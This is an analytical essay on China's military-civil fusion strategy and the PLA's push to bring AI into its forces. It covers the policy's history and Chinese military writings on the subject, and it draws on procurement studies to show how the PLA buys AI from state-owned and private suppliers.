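# Military-civil fusion and the intelligentization of the PLA in Chinese military writings

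## What are military-civil fusion and intelligentization?

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese state's strategy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities. Intelligentization (智能化) is the term used by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, for bringing AI and related technologies into all military activity, from weapons and command to training and logistics. The two ideas developed separately. Fusion is part of economic policy and has forerunners in the 1950s. Intelligentization comes from military theory about how future wars will be fought. The Chinese leadership linked the two in 2017 by including military AI in both. Chinese military authors have since argued that the PLA can adopt AI quickly only with help from civilian companies and universities.

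### From civil-military integration to fusion

In April 1956 Mao Zedong told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, that China should cut military spending to a suitable share and put more into the economy, since only a faster-growing economy could support a stronger defence. He and other leaders then asked military and civilian factories to learn to make both kinds of goods. Liu Jinwei's study of Xi Jinping's statements on fusion, *全面理解和把握习近平关于推动军民融合深度发展重要论述* (2020), includes these episodes in what is essentially the official history, in which each leader builds on the one before.

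Military-civil fusion developed directly from Deng Xiaoping's civil-military integration (军民结合). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, date integration to 1978, although the Chinese phrase is some twenty years older. Deng encouraged the state-owned defence companies to make civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), partly to help the economy and partly to make the defence sector more efficient. In 1984 he suggested that the air force open some of its airfields to civil aviation. He also wanted the defence industry, which had good equipment and strong technical staff, to go into civilian production on a large scale. The Chinese shorthand for this movement is 军转民, "military to civilian". Qi (2019), a Peking University scholar of international relations, records in *总体国家安全能力的生产方式变革* that the movement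 led the defence industry to lose many long-term projects and the teams that worked on them, a loss that Liu leaves out.

After the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse and the Taiwan Strait crisis, Jiang Zemin gave defence more weight and wanted private firms to build the capacity to develop and make military goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion by name in 2007. According to Qi, this changed the policy's direction, because defence factories would go on selling to civilians but civilian firms would now also enter defence work (民参军, which English-language analysts often translate as "spin-on"). Qi illustrates why this seemed necessary with private Chinese companies that were exporting large numbers of good gunsights, periscopes and telescopes but could not sell them to the PLA.

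Xi Jinping raised fusion to a national strategy in March 2015. He complained that it had only just begun to move from a shallow stage to a deep one, and blamed old habits of thought, the lack of a single authority at the top, outdated rules and weak execution. In January 2017 the Politburo created that authority, the Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development under Xi, and the provinces set up their own commissions. Legislation moved more slowly. In 2019, more than ten years after the first proposal for a fusion law, Qi found the bill still on the legislature's list of projects to "actively advance".

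The purpose of fusion had changed along with its direction. Deng wanted a relatively well-equipped defence industry to help a poor country. By March 2017 Xi could argue that China's economic and technological strength had grown enough for fusion in science and technology to go better and faster. According to McFaul and colleagues, the leadership wants fusion to ease the transfer of civilian technology to the PLA and to bring competition to a defence sector that a few state-owned companies have long dominated. The larger ambition is what Chinese documents call an integrated national strategic system, in which economic and military planning serve each other from the start.

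### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages. In mechanized warfare, machines replaced human strength, and armies competed in mobility, range and explosive power. Informatized warfare, from the 1990s on, linked those machines into networks, and the advantage went to the side that could collect information and deny it to the enemy. Intelligentized warfare is the stage they expect next, with AI and autonomous systems at its centre. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a survey of Chinese articles for the American research organisation CNA, found that informatized and intelligentized warfare differ most clearly in the role of people. Information systems assist them, while AI takes over some of what they do. "Intelligentization" is the broader term, covering every military use of AI, whereas "intelligentized warfare" usually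 refers to the fighting itself.

In its 2015 defence white paper, the Chinese government described war as evolving towards informatization. In the 2019 white paper, it added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". Iida Masafumi (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, compares these statements with the debate among PLA authors and shows how little those authors agree on what intelligentized warfare is.

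Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University see intelligentization as a break with the past, comparable to the arrival of gunpowder or the steam engine. Wang Li, who works for the state-owned defence company CETC, says it inherits and develops informatization. Two authors from the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position. He argues that because AI is a kind of information technology, intelligentized warfare must be informatized warfare at a higher level, but that AI could still bring a revolution if it develops far enough.

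This disagreement affects what the PLA should buy and build. If intelligentization replaces the earlier stage, older programmes lose their purpose, but if it grows out of that stage, the PLA needs working vehicles, networks and data before AI can do much for it. The leadership has chosen to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. In November 2020 the defence ministry said that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress in informatization. The National People's Congress's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers the years to 2030, calls for speeding up the "integrated development" of all three.

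### How the two ideas met in 2017

AI was not an obvious part of fusion at first. At the central commission's first meeting in June 2017, Xi gave examples of fields well suited to shared military and civilian use. The examples Liu quotes are the oceans, space, cyberspace, biology and new energy.

A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its national AI development plan. In it the government called for military-civil fusion in AI, so that the technology would support command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment. The state thus explicitly wants a civilian technology programme to serve the PLA.

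On 18 October 2017 Xi told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The general secretary's report to the congress, which meets every five years, sets the terms that officials and officers use afterwards. Xi also used the report to call for deeper military-civil fusion and, as an article in War on the Rocks notes, for "an integrated national strategic system and capabilities". He presented intelligentization and fusion as separate goals, but the State Council's plan had already made fusion a means to intelligentization, and PLA authors developed that argument.

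### Who writes about it, and with what authority

Much of this writing comes from a small group of institutions. The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the PLA's central institution for military theory and defence research and publishes the journal *China Military Science*. The National Defense University (NDU) is the school for senior officers. Each has published an edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the AMS in 2013 and the NDU in 2020. Officers and researchers from both, and from the service academies, also write for the *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper.

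Xi's reports, the Party Charter, the five-year plans and the defence white papers carry the authority of the Party or the state, but an article by one of these people is not a statement of Chinese policy. The *PLA Daily* is an official newspaper, so the subject and general line of a signed article in it are presumably acceptable, though its proposals are the author's own. The weekly series on military data that the AMS ran there in the autumn of 2019 was better evidence of an institution's priorities than a single essay would be, but it did not commit the PLA to anything.

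Pollpeter and Kerrigan give the best measure of how settled the discussion was in its first years. They searched Chinese outlets for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" between the day of Xi's speech and 1 December 2020, and coded the 52 resulting articles by theme. The *PLA Daily* published 69 percent of them, and AMS authors wrote more than a quarter. Most authors never defined intelligent warfare, and one of the few definitions, "the extensive use of AI in various fields of military construction", was very broad.

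The articles had some common ground. Thirty-one dealt with data, algorithms or computing power, which the authors treated as the foundations of the new warfare, and 34 discussed the teaming of humans and machines. Most authors expected people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, and several drew on the Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. A minority thought that combat would become too fast and complex for people, and that machines would eventually replace them entirely. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had no official understanding of the concept's basic attributes, and that it would probably need one before it could write doctrine for using AI in combat.

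The sample has limits, some of which the survey acknowledges. The six outlets are newspapers, not research publications, and their contributors often pass over the technical difficulties. The sample also omits *China Military Science*. The survey is therefore good evidence that the public debate was unsettled, but weaker evidence of what AMS theorists had worked out among themselves.

Later texts state the goal more firmly but leave the concept unsettled. The National People's Congress's 2026 plan calls for the PLA to build an "intelligentized military system" and to speed up the development of both its unmanned, intelligent forces and its means of countering such forces. The plan's defence chapters do not define intelligentized warfare or set rules on how much a machine may decide. They do include a programme to modernize military theory, and new regulations on military theory work took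 effect on 1 March 2026. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, infers from the repeated calls for better theory that the leadership is dissatisfied with existing theory. Military theory covers far more than AI, so this is only indirect evidence that the concept is still being debated.

### What happened to the phrase

Beijing now uses the phrase "military-civil fusion" in public much less than it did. The premier's annual work report included the phrase from 2014 to 2019 but not in 2020, as Ho noted in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*. Martinson (2026) reports in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* that Xi seems to have last used the phrase in public in 2019, and that the 2021 and 2026 five-year plans do not mention fusion, which had its own subsection in the 2016 plan.

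The substance of military-civil fusion is easier to find in the 2026 plan than the term itself. Chapter 56, titled "Consolidation and Enhancement of the Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities" in EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, provides for a "green channel" to bring advanced civilian technology into military use, common military and civilian standards, and shared planning between the armed forces and local governments. The plan still uses the word "fusion" (融合), but with other nouns. It provides for the efficient fusion of "new quality productive forces" with "new quality combat forces", a recent official term for military capabilities built on emerging technologies.

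The evidence suggests that China has not dropped the policy, despite the silence. Fusion remains in the Party Charter as one of seven national strategies, and Quam (2025) considers it perhaps the most significant. Martinson found provincial fusion commissions still at work as late as 2025. Guangdong's 2021 plan has almost nothing on fusion in the main text, but an appendix lists a forthcoming provincial plan for its "deep development", which the province never released.

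Martinson's explanation is that Beijing continued military-civil fusion but stopped talking about it in order to conceal it. American officials had begun to attack fusion by name, and companies and researchers linked to it faced possible sanctions. Some companies have certainly hidden their links to fusion. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) reports that at least 18 listed companies with money from a state fund whose name includes "military-civil fusion" deleted those characters from their shareholder reports or replaced them with asterisks. This shows that the firms were protecting themselves, but not that anyone ordered them to. The survival of a provincial office is also little evidence of how much the office does.

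Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, agrees that foreign criticism mattered but argues that Beijing had shelved fusion by the end of the 2010s. Its replacement was "national strategic integration", a larger and more ambitious effort to direct the most strategic parts of the economy, technology and security towards single national objectives. Cheung therefore sees a new programme where Martinson sees the old one continuing out of public view.

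The history of the wording complicates both accounts. Xi was already pairing fusion with the integrated strategic system in 2017, before the American campaign, and according to Liu the Party's Central Committee paired them again in October 2019. The leadership kept one of two terms it already used together and dropped the one foreign governments had learned to recognise, so it did not need to invent a cover name or a successor. The timing makes foreign pressure the most likely reason, but this is an inference. McFaul and colleagues say only that the reasons are unclear and that the goals for the defence sector are consistent. Tang, who treats chapter 56 simply as the plan's section on fusion, concludes that the ordinary route for civilian technology into the PLA must still be difficult if a special green channel is still needed.

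## Why do Chinese military authors want AI from civilian firms and universities?

Chinese authors who want the PLA to draw on civilian AI broadly argue that companies and universities are ahead of the armed forces in AI and have most of the skilled people, computing power and usable data. They say the state-owned defence companies have worked for decades in a closed system and are slow to adopt outside technology. In their view, the PLA will fall further behind the United States if it relies on these companies alone, whereas fusion would give it direct access to civilian work.

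Few authors make the whole argument. Officers mostly write about the urgency, university leaders about what their laboratories can offer, and scholars of the defence industry about its closed structure. English-language readers know several of the military statements mainly from short extracts translated by the American analyst Kania in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). These extracts show the officers' views but seldom the reasoning behind them.

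### Fusion in the military journals

Military theorists were writing about fusion before they connected it with AI. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, counted 32 articles on "civil-military integration" in *China Military Science*, the AMS journal, between 2013 and 2018. He found 21 on "high-tech local war" between 1999 and 2003, when the PLA was preparing to fight that kind of war. Fusion had evidently become a regular subject. But the themes Thomas picks out from the titles are power projection, power grids, economic construction, science and technology, and integration strategies. They do not include AI, so the count is little evidence of whether the journal's contributors wanted AI from civilian companies.

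*The Science of Military Strategy* is of limited help in answering this question. The AMS published its edition in 2013, four years before Xi made intelligentization a goal. The NDU's 2020 edition revises one that Xiao Tianliang edited in 2017. A passage on AI in the 2020 edition has the standing of a textbook for senior officers, but it is not evidence of the AMS's views.

### Catching up with the United States

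Chinese military strategists feared missing a military revolution before they took an interest in AI. In 2002 the PLA strategist Li Bingyan complained that China's tradition of stratagem and trickery had held back its science and technology. In Thomas's translation, Li urged the PLA to "boldly collect cultural genes from Western military science". The PLA was then trying to catch up in information technology but, by Kania's account, never kept pace. Its strategists feared that AI would open a second "generational gap".

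The AI system that so impressed the PLA in 2016 came from a commercial laboratory. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. By early April *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on the match and its meaning for military command, which Kania's article *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs* (2021) lists among its sources. In Kania's reading, PLA strategists took the result as proof that a machine could handle decisions as complex as those of war. One commentary likened the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since both Go players see every stone and neither can jam the other's view of the board.

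Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi gave the best-known statement of the opportunity. In 2017 he directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Liu wrote of a chance to overtake on the bend (弯道超车), a driving metaphor for passing a stronger rival at a turn in the road. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned, in Kania's translation. On this view, a lead in the old technology counts for less when a new one replaces it.

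This is a reason to hurry, but it would apply equally if the PLA developed all its AI in its own institutes. It supports using civilian suppliers only if civilians are better placed to do the work.

### What civilians can offer

Kania, writing in 2017, considered that claim plainly true. Innovation in AI had moved to private companies such as Baidu, which was then strong in speech recognition and self-driving cars, and SenseTime, which specialised in computer vision. Kania also reports that PLA officers and academics were calling for deeper fusion in AI in particular. *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* (Wang Hsiu-wen, 2025), a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, cites a Chinese count of 3,755 large AI models released worldwide by July 2025, including 1,509 from about 360 Chinese companies. The count shows how many developers China has outside the armed forces, though it doesn't measure the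 models' quality or military usefulness.

Universities also present themselves as useful to the military. In June 2018, You Zheng, a vice president of Tsinghua University in Beijing, published an article on the "road of military-civil fusion" for AI, part of which appears in English in CNAS's *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). You Zheng describes universities as the place where research, talent and innovation meet, and cites Tsinghua's record as proof. The university had an AI teaching group in 1978 and a state key laboratory by 1990. One Tsinghua team had a military project worth more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) on human-machine cooperation in combat. The same team won all three events in an international Google contest with its work on attacking and defending deep-learning systems.

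You concludes that Tsinghua is "duty bound" to serve the national AI strategy. A university leader has an obvious interest in saying so, especially when the military is already paying. Still, the record is an example of what the argument assumes, a civilian team with skills that the PLA wanted and was prepared to fund.

Civilian and military talent overlap more than the argument suggests. Li Deyi, for example, chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and held a post at Tsinghua while serving as a PLA major general. Kania notes that Li had helped lead a military institute that worked on the PLA's integrated command system, and that his academic research included self-driving cars. Through people like Li, the PLA had some access to university research before anyone wrote a plan for it.

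### The closed defence industry

Some of the sharpest criticism of the existing arrangements comes from civilians. Qi, the Peking University scholar, describes traditional defence production as independent, monopolistic and closed. He calls the division between military and civilian production a shackle and wants to embed defence production in the wider economy, from research through to supply. He is writing about defence production as a whole, but his argument applies to AI because commercial AI changes quickly, so a supplier cut off from the civilian market soon has an outdated product.

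People inside the state defence sector have made the complaint too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* reports that in February 2018, days after the American company SpaceX first launched its Falcon Heavy rocket, several experts from a Chinese state aerospace academy called the "lack of utilization of social resources", meaning resources outside the state system, an important constraint on development. Their criticism is stronger evidence than the same complaint from a private company that wants contracts, because their own academy belonged to the protected sector.

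The PLA, as a customer, was part of the problem. Kania found that it tended to prefer the defence industry and that private companies had trouble meeting its standards. General Liu's advice on fusion was accordingly to unify standards and reduce duplication.

The United States was a model for military-civil fusion as well as a rival. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, the Pentagon's programme of the mid-2010s for keeping its military lead through AI, robotics and similar technologies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the *PLA Daily* carried an article in October 2017 on the role of private companies in the programme. The Chinese leadership also wanted an equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, and Kania thinks it may have intended two bodies under the Central Military Commission for that role. *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning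 Lessons from the United States* (2019), published by The Strategy Bridge, also describes this borrowing. Chinese advocates of fusion could therefore present it as something the leading military power already did.

### A proposal in three stages

The most systematic version of the argument in this literature appeared in *中国工程科学*, a civilian engineering journal. In *基于比较分析的人工智能技术创新路径研究*, Fang, Li, Xue and colleagues (2020) compared AI with nuclear and solar technology to work out how China should develop AI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a project on military-civil fusion in Guangdong province. The fourth author is You Zheng, very probably the Tsinghua vice president, since both texts single out intelligent microsystems as a research field. The paper is expert policy advice, and neither the PLA nor the state has adopted it as a plan.

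The comparison covers basic theory, technical development and the market. In this account, nuclear technology had a sound theory before governments built anything with it. Military demand then drove the engineering, from the Manhattan Project to China's bombs of 1964 and 1967, and civilian power stations followed. The account of solar cells is similar. Scientists had known the photovoltaic effect since 1839, but the first important use cited is an American satellite of 1958, classed as military, and a commercial satellite followed in 1962.

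AI differs in all these respects. Its theory is still incomplete, and researchers have mostly developed methods for particular tasks. Landmark systems, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, came from the civilian market. Companies use AI widely and improve it fast, but it is not dependable enough for most defence work. The authors expect civilian uses to outnumber military ones for a long time.

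This history is oversimplified. AT&T's Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the 1958 satellite was scientific, though the US Navy ran the project. The account of AI leaves out the Pentagon, which funded a good deal of early American AI research. The contrast between the military origins of earlier technologies and the civilian origins of AI therefore depends partly on the choice of examples. The narrower claim that by 2020 companies were using and improving AI much faster than armed forces were does not depend on that contrast.

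These authors think the civilian market gives companies little reason to attempt harder problems in AI, so they do not conclude that the military should simply buy what companies make. China's home market is so large that a company can do well by selling ordinary speech or image recognition to one more kind of customer. They call this "involution" (内卷), a term from economic history for putting more and more effort into the same methods for little gain in efficiency. Military problems would force companies to attempt something harder, because a battlefield is unpredictable, information is incomplete, answers must come at once and an opponent is trying to make the system fail.

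Their route has three stages:

1. The PLA matches existing civilian products to military needs. The authors' example is smart security technology, which had a mature civilian market but few military uses. Conversion would widen its use and quickly expose its weaknesses.
2. Military and civilian teams work together on newer technology, including AI security, and aim for general-purpose systems that both can use.
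3. The military pays for advanced research that civilians cannot or will not do, and passes the results to the civilian economy by degrees. Biological intelligence and intelligent microsystems are the suggested fields.

In the last stage, AI comes to resemble nuclear technology, with military demand leading and civilian demand following. To reach this stage, the authors want a new research organisation guided jointly by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. It would pay military and civilian researchers equally for equal work and, at first, share staff with existing institutions through double appointments.

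Commercial developers have produced general-purpose language models since the proposal was written, including R1, which the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025. The authors had held that civilian demand alone could not take AI beyond narrow tasks. The PLA now has much more to convert, which strengthens the case for the first stage. The case for the last stage is weaker, because it rested on the assumption that companies would stop at easy problems.

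The authors expect AI to pass between the military and civilian sectors less easily than nuclear and solar technology did, because the two sectors' needs differ so much. To address this, they propose strengthening military demand and lowering the barriers between the industries. But if the needs are that different, a good civilian product may still need a lot of work before a soldier can rely on it.

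### Newer texts, newer vocabulary

Later authors tend to take the value of fusion for granted. Guo, Du, Yi and colleagues, civilian scholars at East China Normal University, compare arms industries around the world in *军事科技发展趋势下全球军工生产特征、发展动力与政策启示* (2024) and find the United States far ahead. They recommend faster work on disruptive technology, further reform of the defence industry and deep military-civil fusion. The same reforms were already being recommended in 2019, probably both because they remained unfinished and because recommending them had become customary.

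PLA researchers contributed to a series on new military technology in *Study Times*, a leading Party newspaper, in April 2024. In a press summary, *Chinese military researchers zero in on AI-driven navy, space combat*, Liu Zhen (2024) reports that the researchers gave priority to AI in naval warfare and to aerospace combat, and connects the series with Xi's call for "new quality combat power". This is evidence of how PLA authors wanted to use AI, but it does not settle whether they wanted it from civilian firms and universities.

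Sun Bolin (2026), in *强军利器的人工智能技术*, comes closer to the older argument. Sun, an adviser to the civilian Chinese Association of Automation, quotes Xi's economic instruction on the "deep fusion" of AI research with industrial innovation. Sun says the instruction also applies to the military, because AI is entering every part of military affairs, just as it is entering every part of the economy. This explains why the PLA needs AI research that leads to usable products, but it is a weaker argument for civilian suppliers than the one Fang and colleagues made six years earlier.

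### The obstacles Chinese authors admit

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. One group from a Tsinghua laboratory described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an overstatement.

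The case for civilian AI is weakest on data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the navy still kept some records on paper and seldom digitized them. Others said that the PLA tracked its data so poorly that neither its units nor its suppliers could tell what existed. China has not fought a war for more than forty years, and its exercises are less intense than combat. Even in a war, confusion and enemy deception would make the data hard to label correctly.

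Some authors suggest hiring commercial data companies, which could process the material more cheaply and improve its quality. This would help with the paper records but would not produce combat data that nobody has. It would also require the PLA to let outsiders handle sensitive material. Several authors see fusion as one remedy among others and prefer methods that need less data, such as simulation, learning from small samples, or building human knowledge into the system.

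Military AI also has to work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and a product's success in a shopping centre does not show that it can. Bresnick cites authors who worry that an adversary could fool a model with deceptive inputs, corrupt its training data or take control of it. They add that a larger store of data is harder to protect. Civilian researchers can help with these problems, and the prize-winning Tsinghua team worked on this kind of attack.

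Many authors also say that users cannot see why an AI system reached its answer, and some fear that mistakes could kill civilians or start or widen a war. At least one openly calls for caution. Buying from a better company does not remove these reliability problems, because AI in every country had them at the time.

Bresnick's evidence has limits. Authors without access to secret programmes may not know how far the PLA has got. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he also treats recommendations as signs of weakness in the PLA. The articles predate recent language models, which have made some complaints about narrow AI out of date. The lack of combat records and the need to protect secrets are longer-lasting problems.

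China's civilian sector also lags in some technologies the PLA needs, and fusion cannot supply what that sector lacks. The vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors remained well below the best foreign ones, and reported fears in the industry that American restrictions would make the most advanced technology "impossible" to obtain. An intelligent weapon with a poor sensor works from poor information, however good its software is.

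The argument is therefore much more convincing for some uses than for others. Kania judged that the PLA could readily use machine translation and other language technology, and probably already did in intelligence work. Self-driving systems also looked adaptable, as did computer vision for analysing images and recognising targets. For other uses, the PLA would have to collect military data, agree to share it, and then retrain the algorithms on it.

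## How does the PLA obtain civilian AI, and how much does it buy?

The PLA buys AI from companies and universities through public tenders, and uses grants, contests and early investment to draw in new technology. It can also download models that developers have released for anyone to use. The AI-related awards that it published with a price in 2023 and 2024 total $535.5 million. Among organisations that won more than once, private companies won the most contracts, but state-owned companies received most of the money.

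### Where companies meet the military

Procurement records name the winners but seldom show how a company found its military customer. Wang Hsiu-wen tries to explain this, mainly through the example of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (中国指挥与控制学会). The institute, founded in 2012, is formally a civilian learned society, with more than 13,000 individual members and 209 member organisations. But PLA Unit 93216, a research unit responsible for the air force's communications networks, chairs its council.

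The council brings military researchers together with the state arms groups, universities and companies. It has 46 specialist committees on subjects such as unmanned systems and swarm control. The institute holds an annual conference alongside an exhibition of military technology in Beijing, where about 500 private companies showed their products in May 2025. It also runs a national wargaming competition that helps the military find good teams.

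Through all this, a company can learn what the PLA needs before a tender appears, and officers can see what the commercial market offers. Wang lists 20 companies on the council, most of them in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district. Wang calls them private, although at least one, Datang Liancheng, belongs to a state-owned telecommunications group. Wang thinks these companies must already have been working closely with the PLA when they joined. If so, a seat on the council may result from military business as much as lead to it.

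### Grants, laboratories and investment

The PLA's Equipment Development Department runs a programme called Huiyan (慧眼, roughly "discerning eye") to find civilian inventions with military uses. About every six months it invites universities, public research institutes and private companies to apply. A 2021 notice capped grants at 2 million yuan (about $280,000) for technology that still needs development, and at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for technology that could be in military equipment within one to three years. Wang does not say how many grants were awarded or how many inventions reached the troops.

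Contests also help the PLA obtain civilian AI. The air force has held a drone swarm contest, and a defence information society has held one on military uses of large AI models. National laboratories bring in people more than products. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, has the Qiyuan Laboratory in Beijing for basic and applied AI research. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen trains doctoral students jointly with Peking University and Tsinghua.

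State bodies also invest in young companies. One CETC institute has acquired stakes in companies across the drone supply chain. The investors in Baiyang Intelligent, a start-up working on AI for sonar, include a technology-transfer institute under the defence industry regulator and a laboratory of the national space agency. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* (2026), a summary of an essay by three American researchers, also describes subsidies and tax incentives for civilian firms that adapt their products to military use. A privately owned company can therefore still depend heavily on the state.

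### Contracts and money

The fullest public evidence on who wins contracts comes from McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They found 1,560 winners, crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, and looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. They sorted these into state-owned companies, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

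| Repeat winners | State-owned companies | Nontraditional vendors | Research institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40 | 243 | 55 |
| Contracts | about 411 | 764 | 423 |
| Share of contracts | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Known value | $242.9 million | $100.8 million | $43.4 million |
| Share of known value | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| Average known value | $747,340 | $170,048 | $161,438 |
| Contracts with no published value | 21% | 22% | 36% |

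The shares are calculated from the study's figures. The number of state-owned companies' contracts is also calculated from those figures, using the contracts' total value, their average value and the proportion with no price.

Nontraditional vendors won almost half the contracts but only about a quarter of the money, because state-owned companies' contracts were on average more than four times as large. Research institutes inside the state-owned companies won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than the nontraditional vendors' 764 contracts combined. One CETC institute in Nanjing received $5.1 million for a single data system. Contract values are a better guide than contract counts to whom the PLA trusts with large projects, though the counts are a fair guide to how many private companies it deals with.

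These shares cover only the repeat winners, who received $387.1 million of the $535.5 million. McFaul and colleagues did not classify the organisations that won only once. If all of those were nontraditional vendors, the nontraditional share of the total would be about 47 percent, slightly more than the state-owned companies' 45 percent. If none were, it would be 19 percent. Contracts with no published price could raise or lower the share further.

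"AI-related" is also a broad label here, covering drones, specialised chips and other hardware that may carry or support AI, as well as data collection and labelling. Some of the vendors may therefore have sold the PLA equipment for AI but no AI of their own.

The PLA published 1,039 of these awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent. (McFaul and colleagues report 16 percent, which does not match their counts.) The awards' total known value rose 12.5 percent to $183.2 million, so the average award probably shrank slightly. A gap in the records for early 2023 prevents a comparison of the full years.

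McFaul and colleagues see signs of real competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, as did research institutions, while state-owned companies won 63 percent. But this comparison includes only organisations that had already won at least twice, and each notice names no more than three bidders. Across the whole collection, 3,789 organisations appear as bidders, and 1,560 of them won at least one contract. The similar success rates suggest that established private suppliers can compete for this work, but they don't show how a newcomer would do.

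The notices are all public. Secret contracts probably go more often to state-owned companies and to the few private ones with security clearance. If so, the public record overstates the private share.

The figures also do not prove that military-civil fusion brought these companies in, and McFaul and colleagues say the policy's role is unclear. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 opened between 2015 and 2017, just as Xi was raising fusion to a national strategy. But Chinese technology companies in general were also growing rapidly in those years.

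The PLA already had many private AI suppliers in 2020. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from that year and identified 273 suppliers, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. AI accounted for about 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020. The report estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The much lower total for 2023 and 2024 includes only published prices, while the earlier figure is an estimate of the PLA's wider spending, so the difference does not mean that spending fell.

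### The suppliers behind the categories

iFlytek Digital was the most successful nontraditional vendor, with 20 contracts, including a system for processing and translating speech and another to support decisions. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a well-known speech recognition company, until 2021, when the parent reportedly sold its shares. The new owners turned out to include iFlytek executives. iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main public research organisation. McFaul and colleagues still count iFlytek Digital as nontraditional, because they rely on what companies report about themselves.

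Sichuan Tengden won only six of the contracts but is more involved in the PLA's core military work than most private companies. It makes the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that the PLA Rocket Force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden is one of the first companies outside state ownership known to have supplied the PLA with a complete military system. Yet its founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and had helped design the J-10 fighter, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company. McFaul and colleagues present Tengden as a model of what Beijing wants from fusion. It is also a case of defence expertise moving into a private company, rather than of the PLA adopting a civilian invention.

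The research institutions are similarly mixed. The Seven Sons of National Defense, public universities that work closely with the PLA under the supervision of the industry ministry, won 114 contracts. They are Beihang University (in Beijing), Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Northwestern Polytechnical University (in Xi'an), which won 33 of the 114. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won another 92. Almost half the contracts in this category therefore went to institutions with a long history of defence research.

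Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua are better examples of civilian universities working for the PLA. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts, including one for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Both had signed cooperation agreements with state-owned defence companies, and in 2022 Shanghai Jiao Tong's president publicly praised the university's work on military-civil fusion.

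Traditional defence universities still do much of this military work, but other winners had much weaker military connections. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates Chinese universities by their defence links. Of the 51 universities with repeat contracts, it had put 29 in its two highest risk categories, rated 14 as medium or low risk, and not listed eight. East China Normal University, in the low category, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings.

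### What the PLA asks for

Unlike awards, the PLA's requests for proposals show what it hoped to buy rather than what it bought. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, including a large subset reviewed manually. It concentrates on command, intelligence, communications and targeting.

PLA units wanted software to combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and many asked for help detecting submarines. One unit requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, sound and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. The PLA also issued many ordinary requests for translation, weather prediction, network maintenance and security at its bases.

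Most budgets were small, and the PLA often wanted results within three to six months. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They conclude that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply, and that it describes sensitive projects publicly partly to attract companies it does not already know. This fits the award data, which show private companies winning many small contracts.

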